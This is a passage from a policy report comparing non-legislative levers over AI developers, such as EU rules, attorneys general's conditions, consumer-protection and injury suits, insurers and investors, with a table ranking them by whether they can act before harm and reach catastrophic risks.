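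The differences reflect cost. A company can easily show different sign-up pages in Rome and New York, but it usually trains one model for both. If European law requires a test before release or better protection against theft of the model, everyone is likely to benefit. Microsoft, for example, added the EU code's risks to a framework that covers its models generally. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its next image-capable models there because it found European rules too unpredictable.

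Foreign governments can use American courts as well. British Columbia's government is among the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked to move the case to British Columbia, and Infobae reports that the judge will hear that request on 17 December.

### Ranking the alternatives

The ranking below gives most weight to whether a source can act before harm and whether it reaches catastrophic risks.

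| Rank and source | Can it act before harm? | Does it reach catastrophic risks? | What can an internal advocate say? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Attorneys general's conditions | Yes | Yes, but only at OpenAI | "The committee can stop this release" |
| 2. European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, for models offered in the EU | "We may have to prove that we ran this test" |
| 3. FTC and state consumer-protection suits | Sometimes | Mainly where the company has made claims about them | "We told the public we would do this" |
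| 4. Injury suits | Rarely | Poorly | "A jury may read this warning" |
| 5. Insurers | Yes, if they offer cover | Hardly | "This would lower our premium" |
| 6. Investors | Yes, but they may prefer speed | Weakly | "We would have to disclose this" |

Injury suits rank low because a lawsuit can do little about a disaster that would bankrupt the defendant. They would rank much higher for everyday harm from chatbots, since they have led to the most product changes and the number of cases keeps growing. The Commission ranks second more for its powers than for its record. It has barely begun to use those powers, and its first fine under the Digital Services Act took more than two years.

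The attorneys general's conditions come closest to replacing a law, because they give someone inside the company the authority to say no. But they depended on an unusual coincidence, since the developer needed two officials' consent at a time when the public was alarmed about its product. Congress could create similar leverage over every developer by requiring consent before a release, but these alternatives are needed because Congress has not passed that kind of law.
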